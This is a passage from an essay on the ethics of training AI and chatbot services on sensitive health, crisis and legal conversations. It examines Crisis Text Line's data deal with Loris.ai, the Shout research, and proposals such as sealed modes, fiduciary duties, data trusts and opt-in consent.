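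In 2016 Crisis Text Line's website told researchers that it would never share data for commercial use ("Never ever ever"). In *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, used archived web pages and public records to trace what followed. The promise had disappeared by the end of July 2017. Loris.ai, a for-profit company that planned to make customer service software, was formed that November. In January 2018 it received a licence to use transcripts of crisis conversations with identifying details removed. The two organisations had the same chief executive, and Crisis Text Line held a stake in Loris.ai.

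Texters received a link to the terms of service at the start of each conversation. According to Reierson, those terms gave Crisis Text Line broad control over the data for any purpose. Trujillo confirms that texters must accept the privacy policy to use the service. The three main chatbot companies don't currently make consent a condition of use in this way. A teenager in crisis could accept the terms or go without a counsellor. She could have her data deleted later by sending a codeword, if she knew about it.

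Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line first defended it, saying that it had scrubbed the data and that Loris could see the data only in a secure environment. It also cited a 2018 letter in which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, called the organisation a "model steward of personal data". EPIC (2022) replied that the letter concerned academic research and that nobody had mentioned Loris. It argued that no terms of service or scrubbing technique could justify extracting commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments.

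On the Monday after the story, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had stopped sharing data with Loris and had asked Loris to delete what it held. It added that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, and it put a short summary at the top of its terms. These changes followed criticism from privacy experts, politicians and the public, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*.

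The fullest defence is *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, by danah boyd (2022), a technology researcher and founding member of the board. She accepted that terms of service are not consent and that nobody in crisis reads them. She still thought the organisation ought to use texters' conversations to train counsellors, because the next person who texted would get better help. When there were too few volunteers, the organisation also analysed incoming messages to work out who was in most danger. The board refused to sell data to insurers and others who wanted it. She voted for Loris because she hoped that teaching more people to calm a crisis would reduce the need for a crisis line, but wrote that she would not do so again.

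Trujillo says that Crisis Text Line never made money from the relationship, but EPIC's complaint was about the attempt to make money. EPIC had supported academic research on scrubbed conversations, so it objected to the purpose and not to every secondary use. Training counsellors benefits later texters, who are in the same position as the earlier ones, while customer service software mainly benefits businesses and their customers.

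A chatbot company does both at once, because a general model trained on the worker's question serves the next uninsured man as well as business customers. The company could respect boyd's distinction by training a separate health model on health conversations, but that would cost more and give up much of the commercial benefit.

### Shout

The British text line Shout gave researchers its users' conversations for a purpose much closer to its own work. *Foreword from HRH Prince William, The Prince of Wales* reports that over half of Shout's users say they have no one else to talk to.

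In *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021) studied 271,445 Shout conversations, containing about 10.8 million messages. They took a language model already trained on public text and trained it further on the Shout messages by having it predict hidden words. They then used it to classify the stages of a conversation and the behaviour of texters and volunteers. They also trained it to recognise texters who were 13 or under, autistic or non-binary, so that the charity could learn whom it was reaching. Only about 14% of texters had filled in the survey that asked for these details, so the model could infer sensitive facts about people who had never reported them.

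The study had ethics approval, and the researchers worked on a secure server. The charity first removed names, phone numbers and addresses by checking the text against a list of words, which leaves a person's story largely intact. But according to The New Daily's *Royals’ mental health helpline exposed user conversations* (2022), Shout's website promised in March 2020 that "individual conversations cannot and will not ever be shared". That promise was gone by late 2021, and the British data protection regulator was reportedly looking into the matter in February 2022.

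Approval and a good purpose don't cancel a promise. A texter who relied on the promise might have told the volunteer less if she had known about the research. But the research had value, and Ralton's *Can artificial intelligence improve mental health support services?* describes later work on Shout conversations that produced a way to monitor the quality of the help. A rule against all secondary use would have prevented that work too, and future texters would have lost the benefit.

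### Conversations that no click should release

Christakis proposes a protected part of a chatbot, called Sealed Mode, for conversations about health and wellbeing. The company would not use anything a user wrote there for advertising or, apart from narrow safety exceptions, for training. It would delete conversations quickly, and staff could read one only in exceptional cases, leaving a record for auditors. The chatbot could remember a user's illnesses and medicines if she allowed it, but only within Sealed Mode. Encryption and secure hardware would limit what employees could see, so users wouldn't have to rely on a promise. Apple and WhatsApp already process some AI requests on such hardware. Christakis thinks the idea extends in principle to legal advice.

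People might use Sealed Mode to hide abuse. Christakis would therefore have the chatbot decline subjects other than health in that mode, and would keep automated checks for emergencies such as an imminent risk of suicide. A more serious problem is that users have to enter Sealed Mode themselves. Even people with access to OpenAI's separate health space, a partial version of the idea, had most of their health conversations outside it. The worker would probably type his results into the ordinary chat. To protect him, the company's software would have to recognise a health question and apply the sealed rules wherever he asked it.

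The label could also do harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites evidence that telling people they are talking to an AI can deepen their trust in it. A "sealed" notice might similarly encourage the tenant to reveal more, and she would be worse off if the company later weakened the rules, as OpenAI did with its promise about health conversations. So it matters that Christakis wants the protections to be independently verifiable, for instance through a technical standard or a regulator's certificate.

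Utah made some protections compulsory in 2025. House Bill 452 forbids suppliers of mental health chatbots to sell users' messages or share them with third parties. It has a few exceptions, but no general one for users who agree. It would have blocked a deal like the one with Loris if a chatbot had been answering the texts. It doesn't stop a company from training its own models on the messages. It also covers only chatbots that the supplier presents as a source of therapy or mental health treatment, or that a reasonable person would take for one.

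Duties like those of doctors and lawyers could go further. Gross and van Kolfschooten (2026), in *Advertising to the distressed*, observe that confidentiality and professional duties restrict what therapists do with patients' information, but not what chatbot companies do with users' information. The legal scholar Jack Balkin (2016), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, argues that companies entrusted with people's sensitive information should owe those people duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

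Loyalty would matter to the tenant because some conflicts of interest are too serious for a client's consent to excuse. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer can't represent both sides in the same lawsuit, even if both agree. A chatbot may draft both the tenant's defence and her landlord's reply, but barring it from serving both would leave one of them without help. A more sensible rule would stop the company from using what she reveals to improve the service it gives him.

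Companies could object that lawyers learn from every client and use that experience for later clients, including landlords. But a lawyer gains skill and has to keep the facts secret, while a model trained on the whole transcript may retain some of both. By this analogy, the company could train on the tenant's question and the structure of a good answer, but not on her admission about her brother.

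Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that a company can be loyal to users when it also owes duties to shareholders and makes its money from users' data. They worry that calling companies information fiduciaries would reassure people and change little. This is a strong objection to a general duty of loyalty, but a specific rule against training on certain conversations is easier to enforce because a regulator can check whether the company broke it.

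Any such ban could be called paternalistic, since it would overrule the woman in Kwesi and colleagues' interviews who wanted her conversations to help others. A ban on company use would still let her give her transcripts to a university or a charity, as some participants in the JUSTICE survey did, but that would take more work, so fewer people would do it. That is a good reason to limit an absolute ban to the most dangerous material, such as accounts of violence at home, and to let people consent to the use of the rest.

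### Deciding as a group

Another argument against relying on consent starts from how AI models work. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can't foresee everything a model will produce from their data, and can't meaningfully withdraw consent after training. They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which agreeing to training narrows a person's later choices. Their examples include people who allow the use of their financial histories and so help build a system that later refuses them credit.

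The trap argument is less convincing for a single chatbot conversation. Training on the worker's question about his kidneys doesn't create a file on him that a bank would later see. People also freely make many choices that limit later ones, such as taking out a mortgage. The argument is stronger for groups. Thousands of tenants' conversations could teach a model which rights tenants usually don't know about, and landlords could then ask it for advice. One tenant's refusal would prevent almost none of this, and tenants who refused would be harmed along with the rest.

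Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) makes the general point that companies use data about some people to draw conclusions about others like them. She argues that individual consent can't settle whether this is fair to the group, and favours having democratic institutions decide.

*Bottom-up Data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes data trusts, in which people pool the rights they have over their data and appoint trustees who are legally bound to act in their interests. A tenants' trust could hold a data strike on behalf of all its members, who would not have to find the opt-out setting or follow changes in the terms. Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different policies, so that people can choose a trust and leave it.

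The tenant is unlikely to join a trust during the nine days she has to save her home, but a housing charity could enrol people when they first ask it for help. Trustees also need money for lawyers and technical experts, and they might become reluctant to refuse the company if it paid them. A regulator could instead fund trusts through a levy on all AI companies, so that no trust depended on the company it bargained with.

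Review by an ethics board doesn't require anyone to sign up. In England and Wales, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which includes lay members, advises on whether researchers may use identifiable patient records without consent. One condition is that asking patients for consent isn't practicable. A chatbot company would have trouble meeting that condition, because it can ask users on screen at any time.

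Crisis Text Line shows how a board can fail. It had a Data Ethics Committee of outside experts, which reported to its chief data scientist. Reierson cites a member's account that nobody told the committee about Loris. Seven members co-wrote the 2019 paper on the organisation's data sharing, which didn't mention Loris. The organisation cited that paper in its defence the day after Politico's story. The members probably acted in good faith, but by that member's account they had no chance to review the deal.

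A useful board would therefore need the right to see every agreement and the power to stop one, and somebody other than the company would have to appoint it. It couldn't read hundreds of millions of conversations, but it could, at a manageable cost, decide which kinds the company may use, test the filters and publish its reasons. Users should also have a place on it. For a 2024 report on who uses the service, Shout and its partners at Imperial College London consulted nine people who had used it, and Shout says they helped the researchers interpret data from more than 2.5 million conversations. A group that small can notice questions the researchers missed, but it can't represent everyone who texted.

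A board or a trust might also approve a use that the tenant would refuse, so she should keep her own right to refuse, as individuals do under the San code of research ethics. Group approval would then protect people who never found the opt-out switch, and those who did find it could still use it.

### Asking first about health and legal problems

Some measures are worth taking even if the worker's consent is valid. The clearest is to leave health and legal conversations out of training unless the user says yes. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm* (2024) points out that digital mental health services often collect data without the active and explicit consent of people in distress, and that the law generally doesn't treat that data as clinical. Asking would take the worker one tap if he was happy to contribute, and if he wasn't, it would prevent a mistake that the company can't reverse after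 training.

The company would need software to recognise these conversations, and the software would sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 conversations concern health or law, and that the software catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 45 others. The company would have to ask about 140 conversations and would train on five that it should have asked about. It makes sense to accept many false alarms, because the company loses only one training example when a holiday plan is wrongly flagged, while the tenant could lose her home if her admission is missed.

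Companies would object that few people would agree. But if health users agreed at the same rate as people filled in Shout's survey, OpenAI would still have conversations from about 41 million of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week. A bigger problem is that those who agree may differ from those who don't. Surveys often miss particular ages and groups, and a model trained only on willing users might serve the others worse. OpenAI could correct for this by recruiting and paying people from the missing groups, as AfriVoices-KE does with speakers of Kenyan languages.

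The company should ask for consent after the emergency, and it shouldn't count a thumbs-up for a helpful answer as a yes. Christakis recommends the second rule for every conversation. These rules don't protect the tenant's brother, because only the tenant would be asked. The company would still have to remove what she wrote about him, even if she agreed to everything else.
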